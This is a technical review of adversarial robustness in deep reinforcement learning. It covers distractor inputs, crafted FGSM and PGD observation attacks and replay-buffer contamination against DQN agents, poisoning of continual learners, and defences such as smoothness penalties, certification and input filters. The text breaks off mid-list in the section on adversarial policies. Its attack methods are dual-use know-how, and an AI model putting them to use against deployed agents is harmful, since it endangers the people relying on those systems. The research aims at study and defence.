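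| Task | Real inputs | Return with 6 distractors | With 50 | With 100 | With real inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker-walk | 24 | 857 | 902 | 414 | 785 |
| cheetah-run | 17 | 508 | 113 | 63 | 472 |
| reacher-hard | 6 | 748 | 12 | 8 | 925 |

The six-distractor version contains only signals of the first kind. In these tasks, the ratio of distractors to real inputs predicted failure better than the number of distractors did. But Humanoid failed at a ratio that the other robots tolerated, which suggests that this rule does not hold for every task.

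Patternless noise seems to do less harm than patterned distractors. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) added up to 128 independent noise inputs to 20 simulated tasks and found only moderate drops in performance after about two million training steps. But training was much longer than in the tests with patterned distractors, so the type of noise may not explain the whole difference.

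Filters that rely on statistical association can reduce performance. On walker-walk with 50 distractors, SAC scored 902 with all the inputs but only 129 with the 24 inputs most closely associated with the agent's actions, even though the filter was given the number of real inputs. A signal can be associated with the actions without responding to them, for example because both change over the course of an episode.

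Interventional Boundary Discovery, a method by Liu and colleagues, tests whether the agent can influence each input. It records 80 runs under a simple preset policy and 80 under completely random actions, then keeps an input only if its typical movement differs significantly between the two sets. On the reacher-hard task with 50 distractors, SAC scored 929 using the inputs the method kept, about the same as with the real inputs alone. But the method would also discard inputs that matter even though the agent can't influence them, such as a traffic light for a driver.

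The comparison did not include ANF, which keeps the connections that training has made strong. A drifting signal might help a critic predict how much reward is left in an episode, in which case the signal's connections could survive ANF's pruning.

### When every input contains some noise

ANF needs some inputs that it can safely disconnect. Luo and colleagues made sure there were none by multiplying the real readings and 32 noise values by a fixed random matrix, so that every input became a mixture of both. The matrix is invertible, so the mixing loses no information.

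A small example shows why noise is hard to remove. Suppose an agent receives two inputs, s + n and s − n, where s is a real reading with a standard deviation of 1 and n is noise with a standard deviation of 8. Noise makes up more than 98% of the variance of each input, yet their average is exactly s. Deleting either input would ruin the estimate. Small errors in the weights also matter. Weights of 0.55 and 0.45, instead of 0.5 each, give s + 0.1n, which leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.8.

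All seven algorithms in the study lost a lot of performance as the mixed-in noise grew, even with layer normalization. DeepMDP and SimSR, which train the network to predict its own next internal representation, held up best. Independent noise is unpredictable, so a representation that leaves it out is easier to predict.

Luo and colleagues also measured filtering directly. Their denoising factor compares P, the average distance between the representations of one true state under different noise, with N, the average distance for randomly chosen observations:

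(N − P) / (N + P)

If P is 1 and N is 4, the factor is 0.6. A perfect filter scores 1 because noise does not change the representation. The measure tests what a network ignores, and a network that has lost its plasticity could still score well.

### Distracting images

In camera images, the irrelevant part is often the background. *MaDi* (2023) adds a small network that learns to mask distracting pixels. After 100,000 training steps on a robot arm with a clean background, it performed better than three other methods when random videos played behind the target. The experiment tests how well a trained agent ignores new distractions, but not whether an agent can learn while they are present.

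Noise causes an additional problem for agents that learn a model of their environment, because many train that model to reconstruct the whole image. A self-driving car's model then uses capacity on the leaves of nearby trees as well as on traffic lights. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) drops the reconstruction. Its method, VIBES, trains a compact internal state to predict the reward and the next internal state. A second network predicts the next internal state from the full history of observations and actions. If the second network predicts better, the compact state has lost information it needed, and training corrects this.

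Freed and colleagues report that VIBES achieved the highest average return on the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated robots with strong visual distractions. It also performed well on a 100-link swimming robot with 401 numerical inputs. Their proofs do not guarantee that VIBES discards distractors, since an internal state that kept the entire history would predict just as well. The limited capacity of the internal state encourages VIBES to discard them.

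## Atari agents attacked while they are still learning

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained DQN agents on the Atari games Breakout and Pong until the agents' scores were close to their best. They then continued training while an attacker altered each observation with probability p before the agent received it. The attacker computed these alterations from the agent's own weights, whereas the errors in the noisy-sensor and irrelevant-input experiments were unrelated to the agent's weaknesses.

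The agents' scores fell and then recovered at attack rates of p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, but at p = 0.8 and p = 1.0 they did not recover before the experiment ended. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, found the same pattern at these four rates on cart-pole.

The attacker could change the pixels of the Atari games but not the rewards, the rules or the agent's training settings. It always knew the network's current weights, so it could update its FGSM perturbations as the agent changed. Each perturbation was meant to make the agent prefer an action other than the correct one. No pixel could change by more than 0.004, which is about one step on a brightness scale of 256 levels. A person would still see the same ball and paddle, but such a change can shift the output of the linear unit with 28,224 inputs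 described earlier by about 111 times the average weight.

### From an altered screen to a changed policy

Suppose the ball in Breakout is falling on the left and the attacker alters the screen s to s + δ. The damage can then spread in four steps:

1. The agent receives s + δ and moves the paddle right. The game continues from the true state, so the paddle misses the ball.
2. The replay buffer stores s + δ twice, as the next observation of the previous transition and as the starting observation of the new one.
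3. When training draws the previous transition, the critic evaluates s + δ to form the bootstrapped target. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.99 and the best action is worth 10 on the true screen, but the target network gives it 8 on the altered one and rates no other action higher. The target drops from 9.9 to 7.92, and training marks down an action that was in fact good.
4. The altered screen is almost identical to the true one, so an update for one also changes the estimates for the other. The agent may then choose badly on clean screens, meaning screens that nobody has altered.

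A perturbation can also raise the target, if it lifts the estimate of a wrong action above 10.

Each altered screen appears in two transitions, so the attack contaminates a larger share of the buffer than p. If the attacker picks screens independently, both observations in a transition are clean with probability (1 − p)², which is 64% at p = 0.2, 36% at 0.4, 4% at 0.8 and zero at 1.0.

The same data can also help the agent, because the transition that starts from s + δ records what happened after the paddle moved right. The agent can learn from it that moving right is a bad choice on that screen. As its estimates for altered screens improve, so do the targets. But the attacker keeps computing new perturbations against the updated weights, so the agent recovers only if what it learns from old perturbations also protects it against new ones.

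### Why scores fell and then recovered

At the two lower rates, scores fell almost steadily to a minimum and then began to rise. Behzadan and Munir attribute this to the replay buffer, which holds only clean experience when the attack starts. At first, random batches contain too few altered screens for the agent to adapt to them, and scores begin to recover once the altered screens reach a "critical mass". In a buffer of 50,000 transitions with p = 0.4, about 4% of the starting observations are altered after 5,000 steps and about 40% after 50,000.

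This explanation is incomplete because it does not account for the agents attacked at p = 0.8, which did not recover at all. Altered screens accumulate twice as fast at p = 0.8 as at 0.4, so these agents should have reached the critical mass and recovered sooner.

To explain the upper limit, Behzadan and Hsu model the average TD error for a state as a mixture of errors from clean and altered experience, with the altered part adding a bias. They conclude that the agent can overcome this bias if p is below 0.5, so that clean experience outnumbers altered experience. The argument assumes that every attack succeeds and that training samples the buffer uniformly, but the DQN settings listed in the paper use prioritized replay, which samples some transitions more often than others.

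The paper also doesn't show how the limit of 0.5 follows from the derivation's first requirement, that the share of clean experience keep rising. With a fixed p, that share falls as the buffer refills and then levels off. The experiments don't establish the limit either, because recovery at 0.4 and failure at 0.8 fit any threshold between those rates.

The cart-pole results are better evidence that the buffer matters. Agents at the two higher rates performed best early on, but this peak faded about 50,000 steps after the attack began, when new experience had overwritten the entire buffer. Behzadan and Hsu attribute the peak to the clean experience that remained until then.

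### Two ways of exploring

Behzadan and Munir ran every attack on two versions of DQN that explore differently. The standard version uses ε-greedy exploration: it takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The other version uses NoisyNet, which adds random noise to some of the network's weights and learns how large that noise should be. The noise varies the value estimates, which in turn varies the actions the agent chooses.

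At p = 0.2 and 0.4, the ε-greedy agents' scores fell less, but the NoisyNet agents began to recover after fewer training steps. Behzadan and Munir then tested the agents by attacking every screen, with the same method and per-pixel limit. Agents trained under attack withstood it better than agents trained only on clean screens, and ε-greedy agents did better than NoisyNet agents in every case. The researchers suggest that the ε-greedy agents' slower recovery exposed them to more altered screens, but leave the question to future work.

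Behzadan and Munir's next paper, *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (2018), suggests the opposite. It compared the same two kinds of agent on Enduro, Assault and a game it calls Blackout, probably meaning Breakout. Attacks on trained agents harmed NoisyNet less than standard DQN in all three games. NoisyNet also withstood attacks during training better, and was almost unaffected on Assault. In the during-training experiment, the attacker did not know the agent's weights and used a substitute network instead. Random changes to the real agent's weights may make such a substitute less useful, which could explain part of the difference from the 2017 result. The team trained only two networks per method and game, so neither way of exploring is clearly safer.

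The title of the 2017 paper applies best to the agents that recovered. They played almost as well on clean screens as unattacked agents and resisted the later attack better. However, they had already faced that kind of attack in training. Behzadan and Hsu note that training on one kind of perturbation improves resistance to perturbations made in the same way, so it remains unclear how the agents would cope with a different method.

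### What the failure to recover shows

At p = 0.8 and 1.0, the agents also played very badly on clean screens after training. Training under attack had changed their weights for the worse. If the altered screens had only misled the agents without changing their weights, the agents would have played normally once the attack stopped.

A bad policy doesn't show that a network can no longer learn, though. These agents had trained for a long time on distorted targets and the results of their own mistakes, and a fully plastic network would also learn to play badly from such data. Behzadan and Munir did not measure plasticity, for example by counting dead units, or report whether the value estimates diverged. Bordne and Biedenkapp consider such divergence catastrophic in any setting and more likely under noise.

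The recovery at the lower rates is evidence against one version of the claimed chain, in which crafted input quickly destroys a network's ability to learn. The agents at p = 0.4 regained their scores while the attack continued. But the damage might require a higher rate or a longer attack.

The experiment covers two games and one attack method, and agents that had not recovered by the end might have recovered later. It also lacks a run with random noise of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the attacker's knowledge of the weights. The linear example suggests, though, that such faint random noise would do very little.

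### Telling a damaged network from an unsolvable task

The agents may also have failed because the attack made the games impossible to play well. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, prove that randomising what an agent observes during training can leave too little information about the real environment for any learning method to succeed.

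That seems unlikely in Breakout and Pong, because a brightness change of one step hides almost nothing. A policy that ignored such tiny differences could play about as well as before. DQN may still have been unable to find that policy while the attacker kept adjusting to it.

A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations. It would take the network of an agent that failed at p = 1.0 and a freshly initialised one, and train a copy of each with the attack and another without it. All four runs would start with empty replay buffers, since the old buffer is full of altered screens. There are three informative outcomes:

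- The fresh network learns the clean game and the old one does not. The old network has then lost plasticity.
- Both networks learn the clean game, but neither learns under attack. The old network can still learn, and the attack makes the game too hard for DQN.
- Both networks learn the clean game, but only the fresh one learns under attack. The attacked game is then learnable, and the old weights are a poor starting point for it.

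This design depends on stopping the attack. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) similarly separates how well a robot policy with frozen weights performs during an attack from how well it recovers afterwards.

Plasticity injection provides a second test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) recommends copying an agent that has stopped improving, adding fresh weights to the copy, and comparing how the two learn afterward. Without any attack, this test suggested that a Phoenix agent had lost its plasticity after about 25 million frames, while a Robotank agent showed no sign of plasticity loss. If injection let a failed Breakout agent recover while the attack continued, the network's condition must have contributed to the failure. Counting dead units and tracking value estimates in the same runs would show whether either changed before the scores fell.

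### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Behzadan and Munir varied how often the attacker struck but kept the same limit on each perturbation. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) argue against training with a fixed strength because the harm a perturbation does can depend on the agent's situation. An agent crossing open ground may lose nearly all of its observation and still recover. On a narrow bridge, the same loss can make crossing virtually impossible, even with unlimited training. A strength that is safe on the bridge teaches the agent little elsewhere, while one that challenges it elsewhere may leave it no chance of earning reward on the bridge.

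Their method adapts the strength to the situation. An attack is reward-preserving if an agent that adapts to it can still achieve

Q_attacked ≥ Q_worst + α · (Q_clean − Q_worst)

Q_clean is the best return the agent could expect without an attack, and Q_worst is the best it could expect under the strongest attack allowed. α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the difference between them that the agent must still be able to gain above Q_worst. If Q_clean is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 achievable.

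Nobody knows these best possible returns for a complex task, so Schott and colleagues estimate them. They use a delayed copy of the agent as a reference and train an extra critic to predict the copy's return at each attack strength. The method then looks for the greatest strength that still meets the condition, although it sometimes applies a stronger perturbation to give the critic varied data. The critic has to keep learning as the agent changes. If its predictions become inaccurate, the attack strength may fall to zero or jump to its maximum, and the agent may lose its ability to resist attacks or even to do the original task.

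The team tested the method on HalfCheetah by continuing to train a trained SAC agent for 30 million steps while attacking its observations, with three runs per setting. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed strength resisted attacks of that strength but coped poorly with much weaker or stronger ones. Randomly varying the strength made agents robust over a wider range. The reward-preserving method with α = 0.6 gave higher returns than random variation, both at every attack strength tested and without an attack.

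Three runs on one simulated robot are limited evidence, and Schott and colleagues did not measure plasticity. But their approach could help interpret a failure like the one in Breakout. If the reference copy earns a good return under a given attack, the task must be solvable under that attack, so a learning agent's failure must have another cause.

### Tampering with image classifiers that keep learning

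Researchers have studied attacks on plasticity more directly in continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, trained image classifiers on ten classes of handwritten digits or small photographs, adding one class at a time. In 4,480 runs, some without an attack for comparison, they tested whether tampering with one class could prevent a network from learning that class or a later one. They used three learning algorithms designed to limit forgetting.

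Wrong labels in an earlier class lowered accuracy on a later one by up to 62% for digits and 40% for photographs. Subtle perturbations of the class being learned usually reduced accuracy on its unaltered test images to nearly zero. Perturbing only the preceding class often lowered accuracy on the next one slightly or left it unchanged, but sometimes raised it, in one case by more than 20%.

Kluss and Bunzel describe these effects as attacks on plasticity, but they measure accuracy on the new class. A network that has learned perturbed images may fail on clean ones because the two differ, even if it could learn them quickly. False labels can also interfere with later learning by contradicting the correct ones, and two of the three algorithms may repeat the contradiction when they replay stored examples. Kluss and Bunzel did not count dead units or test whether further clean training would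 repair the networks.

An attacker may not even need to know the network. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, had already shown that standard image corruptions such as blur, applied to the training images of a single task, reduced accuracy on both earlier and later tasks. When a network trained on all the classes together, the same corruption did not affect the clean classes, so the harm to other tasks depended on learning the tasks one after another. The learners in this study stored no old examples, so contaminated memory cannot explain the harm. One possible reason is that their safeguards against forgetting also preserved what they had learned from the corrupted images.

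Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the weights before each task, checking afterwards for signs of tampering, and restoring the saved weights if the check finds any. A DQN agent would also have to discard the altered transitions in its replay buffer, or the restored network would train on them again.

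## Trained agents under random noise and crafted perturbations

False input can mislead an agent whose weights are frozen, but it cannot change the agent's network. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) compared the effects of random noise and FGSM perturbations on a trained Pong agent. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect, while noise of 0.05 or more did severe harm. FGSM perturbations harmed the agent at far lower levels.

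Kos and Song found that an attacker could succeed by perturbing only a fraction of the frames, those where the agent's value estimate was high. They also found that further training on screens with random noise or FGSM perturbations made agents more resilient.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the weakness depended on the game or the learning algorithm. They attacked agents trained on four Atari games with three algorithms: DQN, A3C and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. In many cases, an FGSM perturbation of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more, and DQN agents were the most vulnerable. A change of 0.001 is only a quarter of a step on the 256-level brightness scale, which is too small to store in a screen image, so the attacker has to alter the numbers after the image has been converted for the network.

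A second attack concentrated the same total change in a few pixels. At 0.001 per pixel, the total for 28,224 inputs is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, the most effective change was to draw a fake ball below the real one. These concentrated attacks did the most harm for a given total change, though a person could see them.

Perturbations computed on one agent also harmed other agents trained for the same game. They did less harm when the two agents were trained with different algorithms, but the damage was still significant in most games. An attacker could therefore train a substitute agent and compute perturbations on it, without access to the target agent's weights.

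Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. They showed in 2017 that trained policies share a weakness with image classifiers, but later attacks are much stronger than a single FGSM step.

### Why a crafted change needs so little strength

As with the linear unit described earlier, crafted changes add up while random ones mostly cancel. If a linear score over 42 by 42 pixels has weights of equal size m, a crafted change of e per pixel shifts the score by 1,764em.

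If the signs are random instead, each pixel contributes a variance of (em)². These variances add up to 1,764(em)², so the typical shift is the square root of that, 42em. The crafted change is 42 times as strong. A random perturbation with even half the crafted one's effect would be 21 standard deviations from the mean, which is practically impossible.

In this model, random signs need a size of 0.042 per pixel to match a crafted change of 0.001. That lies between the noise level that Kos and Song's agent tolerated and the level that did severe harm, but the agreement may be a coincidence because a real policy departs from the model in several ways:

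- Weights differ in size. In general, the ratio is the sum of the weights' sizes divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If only 100 pixels matter, and matter equally, the ratio falls from 42 to 10.
- A ReLU network is linear only near the current input. A larger perturbation switches units on and off, and the original gradient may then point in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several small steps, recomputes the gradient each time and pulls the result back within the limit.
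- A shift in the scores matters only if it changes the action. An agent with a clear favourite can absorb a large shift, while one that is nearly undecided may change its choice after a tiny one.
- Random noise gets a fresh chance at every frame, so over a long game an unusually large error may coincide with a critical moment.

By the same argument, crafted perturbations should have a much smaller advantage over random noise when an agent has few inputs. The ratio is about 4 for a simulated robot with 17 readings and under 3 for a moon lander with eight. An attacker can still do great harm to such agents by planning ahead.

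### Attackers that plan ahead

FGSM perturbs an observation to worsen the agent's current decision. An attacker who plans further ahead might give a walking robot a slightly wrong joint angle that does no immediate harm but makes the robot fall twenty steps later.

The state-adversarial decision process, a model of false observations from a 2020 paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, also covers such attackers. If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP of its own. It sees the true state s, chooses a false reading from the permitted set B(s) as its action, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. The attacker can therefore learn its strategy by reinforcement learning.

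How well such an attack works depends on how well the attacker has been trained. A badly tuned attacker may fail against a fragile agent and so make the agent look robust.

### Training for the worst case

One defence exposes the agent to attacks during training, which made some of Behzadan and Munir's Atari agents more resistant. The algorithm ATLA trains the attacker too, alternating between it and the agent, so the method needs extra experience.

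Smoothness regularization avoids that cost by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · (largest change in the policy within B(s))

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 when it receives the true reading, and the worst permitted reading changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.15, and the agent is trained to reduce it. The weight λ sets how much performance on true readings the agent may give up to do so.

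Finding the exact worst reading takes a lot of computation, so implementations compute an outer bound by passing intervals through the network. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the unit max(0, 2x − 1) outputs a value between 0 and 0.2. Repeating this layer by layer gives limits that the network's output cannot exceed for any permitted reading, though these limits may be much wider than necessary.

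Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a corrected version of the mathematical justification for this penalty. The most that an optimal attacker can take from the agent's return is

loss of return ≤ [2·R_max / (1 − γ)²] · D

R_max is the largest absolute reward, and D is the policy's worst change in total variation, averaged over the states the agent visits. The bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the factor in brackets is 20,000, while the return can't exceed 100. D would have to be below 0.005 for the bound to rule out losing the entire return. The bound shows why smoothness should help, but it guarantees little about how a particular agent will perform.

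### Eight methods against 2,328 attackers each

Andam and colleagues tested eight training methods on three simulated robots. For each method and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers, using three families of learned attack with different settings. Earlier studies had used far fewer, such as 30, 50 or 216. The evaluation took about 33,000 hours of processor time.

These are the results for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, when the attacker could change each reading by up to 0.05. The last column gives the lowest return among the three attack families.

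| Training method | Return without attack | Lowest return under attack |
|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL, which favours actions with a good worst-case value | 6,403 | 185 |
| Smoothness penalty (SA-Reg) | 6,129 | 401 |
| Radial, which trains on the worst-case loss | 3,114 | 543 |
| Radial with the smoothness penalty | 4,588 | 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL with the smoothness penalty | 4,800 | 4,444 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,644 |

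Under attack, the two agents with the highest clean returns lost more than 90% of those returns. The smoothness penalty was not enough by itself, but it helped greatly when combined with either of the other methods. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL's return fell from 5,666 to −89 under attack, and adding the penalty raised the return under attack to 4,397.

RaC-Radial belongs to a family of methods from Andam and colleagues that adjust λ during training instead of fixing it in advance. One version sets a maximum acceptable loss under attack, such as 20% of the clean return, and raises λ whenever the estimated loss exceeds it. On each robot, a method from this family had the best worst-case result. On HalfCheetah, the best one kept 4,802 of its 4,983 points.

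An agent can exceed its chosen tolerance because the practical version of the method drops some terms of the bound and estimates others from samples. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, RaC-Radial trained with a tolerance of 20% but lost 43% of its return under attack. Its return was still the highest of any method under attack on that robot. For each method, Andam and colleagues report only the trained agent that did best under attack, so the figures show what a method can achieve with careful tuning and selection, not what a typical run produces.

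### Guarantees against every permitted attack

An agent that withstands 2,328 attackers may still fail against another. Certification methods aim to prove a minimum performance that holds under every permitted perturbation.

One method, CARRL, applies interval bounds to the agent's value estimates. Suppose an agent values two actions at 10 and 9, but readings within the permitted range could lower these estimates to 4 and 7. CARRL takes the second action because its guaranteed value is higher.

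Another approach, randomized smoothing, defends the agent with random noise. Before each decision, it adds noise from a bell curve of width σ to the reading. An attacker who shifts the reading only shifts the centre of that curve, and two overlapping curves produce mostly the same readings. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, show that if the changes to all readings add up to at most ε, the total variation distance between the two curves is no more than

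2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With σ at 0.05 and ε at 0.01, the result is 0.08. If an agent's return always lies between 0 and 100 and averages 80 with the smoothing noise, such a perturbation can lower the average by at most 8 points, to 72. At an ε of 0.1, the guaranteed average is only about 12, and at 0.2 the guarantee disappears.

These budgets are much smaller than they look next to the limits in attack experiments, because ε covers the whole episode. An attacker allowed to change eight readings by 0.05 at each of 100 steps could make changes totaling 40. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. They argue that this still captures lasting effects, since an early error influences everything that follows, but a real attacker could keep reacting to the agent's actions.

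Their own contribution is to certify a measure of return that penalises risk:

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)], with β below zero

An agent that gets 0 or 100 with equal probability averages 50, but its value under the risk-averse measure with β = −0.01 is only 38. Agents that Li and colleagues trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified minimums than agents trained to maximize average reward, particularly with larger perturbation budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered the certified minimum again because the policies became overly cautious.

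### Korkmaz's objection

All these defences depend on the permitted set B(s), which usually limits how much each pixel or reading can change. Korkmaz (2023) argues in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* that robustness within this set may be weak evidence of robustness to other changes, and that training for it can make an agent more sensitive to changes outside the set.

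For example, when a white paddle on a black background moves sideways by one pixel, the game looks almost the same to a person, but the pixels at the paddle's edges change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. These changes far exceed a limit such as 0.01 per pixel, so a guarantee for B(s) does not apply.

Korkmaz tested several such changes on trained agents in five Atari games: brightness and contrast, blur, small rotations, shifts, compression artefacts and slight changes of perspective. None of these changes used knowledge of the agent. She compared them with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's preferred action. In the figures below, 0 means no loss of performance and 1 means a complete loss.

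| Game | Carlini–Wagner attack | Brightness and contrast | Blur | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JamesBond | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| TimePilot | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Riverraid | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shift in JamesBond was one pixel in one direction. Many of the changes were also smaller than the crafted ones on a measure of how different two images look to people, though the blur in BankHeist, the fifth game, was larger.

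Despite these results, crafted perturbations could still be worse than ordinary image changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops at the nearest wrong action, which may be fairly harmless, so an attack aimed at the most damaging action could do more harm. The results are also consistent with Kos and Song's finding that agents tolerate faint random noise, because noise changes from frame to frame and partly cancels out, while a shift or rotation moves every object in the same way for the whole game.

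Korkmaz also reports that agents trained to resist adversarial perturbations were more vulnerable than ordinary agents to several of these changes. The tests included a version of DQN with the 2020 paper's smoothness penalty. The added vulnerability is the stronger part of her objection, because it means the defence can create a weakness as well as fail to remove one.

### Testing many kinds of change at once

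Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) test that objection more broadly in *RobustRLlib*. They trained standard and robust algorithms, froze them and evaluated them under 273 disturbance configurations, including errors in observations and actions, altered physics, delays and changes in the scene. Each result uses five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition.

In the main comparison, robust methods beat standard ones at every level of disturbance. On a scale where 100 is a fixed reference return for each task, they led by 10.3 points at the mildest level but only 5.1 at the strongest. Both groups performed much worse as the disturbances grew.

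The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. A variant of ATLA with the smoothness penalty, designed for false observations, had the best results for both observation errors and errors in the robot's actions. Training with randomly varied physics, which targets changes in the environment, also gave the best results when actions arrived late. Robustness can evidently carry over to other disturbances, so Korkmaz's objection does not always hold. But when Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances, the strongest online and offline robust methods both fell below half their normal scores.

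They also tested a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. Under the strongest blur, it kept 33% of its normal performance. A change in brightness altered the image seven times as much but barely reduced performance. In JamesBond, however, changes in brightness and contrast did more harm than blur. The size of a change to an image is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does, and a result for one agent may not apply to another.

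### When the defence does more harm than the attack

Some defences filter the network's input without changing the network itself. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested six such filters on DQN, PPO and SAC agents in LunarLander, a landing task, and Highway, a driving task. Together with the different attacks and controls, there were 192 configurations of 600 episodes each.

They measured the average return over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.05, as a fraction of the unattacked agent's return. A score of 1 means no loss, and a negative score means the return was negative.

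| Agent and attack | No defence | Averaging the last three readings | Rounding to 16 levels | Replacing suspicious readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN, FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.933 | 0.979 |
| Highway, SAC, FGSM | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.987 | 0.153 |

The lowest score in the table comes from a detector that replaces suspicious readings with the last one it classified as clean. If it wrongly flags several readings in a row, the agent has to act on old information. For the SAC and PPO agents on LunarLander, a filter that clips unusual readings did more harm than the detector. Rounding also adds errors. If a reading between −1 and 1 is rounded to one of 16 evenly spaced levels, the levels are 0.133 apart, so rounding can change the reading by up to 0.067, which is more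 than the strongest attack was allowed to change it.

Temporal smoothing, which averages recent readings, was the most useful defence on LunarLander. It improved five of the six DQN and SAC results there, though some gains were tiny. But it nearly halved the score of the SAC driver, which the attacks had barely affected. This conflicts with Mohan and colleagues' description of smoothing as performing strongly throughout. One likely reason for the drop is delay, since the average of an object's last three positions is where it was one step ago if it moves at constant speed.

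The PPO results on LunarLander are weak evidence about robustness because the agent played so poorly without an attack that some attacks improved its score. The attacker also computed its perturbations without taking the filter into account, which makes any filter look better than it would against an attacker who knew about it.

### Crafted perturbations against world models

Much recent work uses agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how their situation will change. Agents in the Dreamer family compress each camera image into an internal state, carry that state from step to step and train their actor on predicted futures. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four trained agents from this family on 20 tasks, keeping the agents' weights fixed.

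The experiments compared random noise with five crafted attacks under the same limits on how much each pixel could change. One attack makes the state inferred from the image differ from the state predicted from memory. The scores below have a maximum of 1 and are averaged over a range of perturbation sizes.

| Agent | Robot-arm tasks, random noise | Robot-arm tasks, crafted | DeepMind Control tasks, random noise | DeepMind Control tasks, crafted |
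|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The gap that Kos and Song found in 2017 therefore persists in a newer kind of agent. It is larger than the table shows, because this attack was the most harmful of the five in only 4 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, while an attack that lowered the critic's value estimate was the most harmful in 32. The actor chooses the actions, not the critic, so the attack on the critic's estimate presumably works by distorting the internal state that both depend on.

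Filters such as image compression recovered part of the lost performance when the attacker ignored them. They helped less when the attacker took them into account, which is a reason to be cautious about the successes of temporal smoothing.

### Recovery when clean input returns

Because its weights are fixed, a frozen agent recovers once clean input returns, unless memory or the physical situation carries the error forward.

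Many agents have some memory, so false observations can affect them after an attack stops. An Atari agent that receives the last four frames still has an altered frame in its input for the next three decisions. The moving average in RoAd-RL keeps a false reading for two more steps. An error in a recurrent agent's internal state may last much longer. The physical effects can be permanent, because a lander that has crashed cannot recover even if its later readings are accurate.

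In ARB4WM's timing tests on four DeepMind Control tasks, the attack on the predicted state reduced Dreamer's average score to 0.585 when it altered every frame. The score was 0.748 when the attack altered only the first half of each episode and 0.802 when it altered only the second half. When it altered every fourth frame, the score was 0.950, close to the 0.966 under equally sparse random noise.

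Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the greater harm of early attacks to errors that persist in the agent's internal state, but this effect appears to be small. If Dreamer scored at the fully attacked rate for half the episode and at about 0.966 for the other half, its average would be 0.776. Its actual score after an early attack was 0.028 lower. The same estimate for the other three agents gives differences of 0.02 to 0.05. The estimate assumes that a continuous attack does equal harm in both halves of an episode, but it suggests that the agents recovered most of their performance once the images were clean again.

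The remaining loss may not come from memory. An early attack may leave a robot on the ground, and it needs time to get up even if its internal state is accurate. To separate the two causes, researchers could stop the attack halfway through each run and clear the internal state in only one of two groups of runs. If the agents recovered equally fast in both groups, the delay would come from the robot's physical position.

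## Game-playing agents defeated by opponents' strange behaviour

An agent can also fail when all its observations are accurate. In a two-player game, the opponent can create situations that the agent never encountered in training. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to do this. They use "adversarial policy" to mean a way of playing that exploits the weaknesses of one particular agent, called the victim. The attacker controls only its own moves and cannot directly alter the victim's observations.

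### Winning by falling over

The victims were simulated humanoid robots that another team had trained in pairs, each against old versions of its opponent, for at least 680 million steps. A victim observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. There were three main games:

- You Shall Not Pass: a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it.
- Kick and Defend: a kicker takes a penalty against a goalie.
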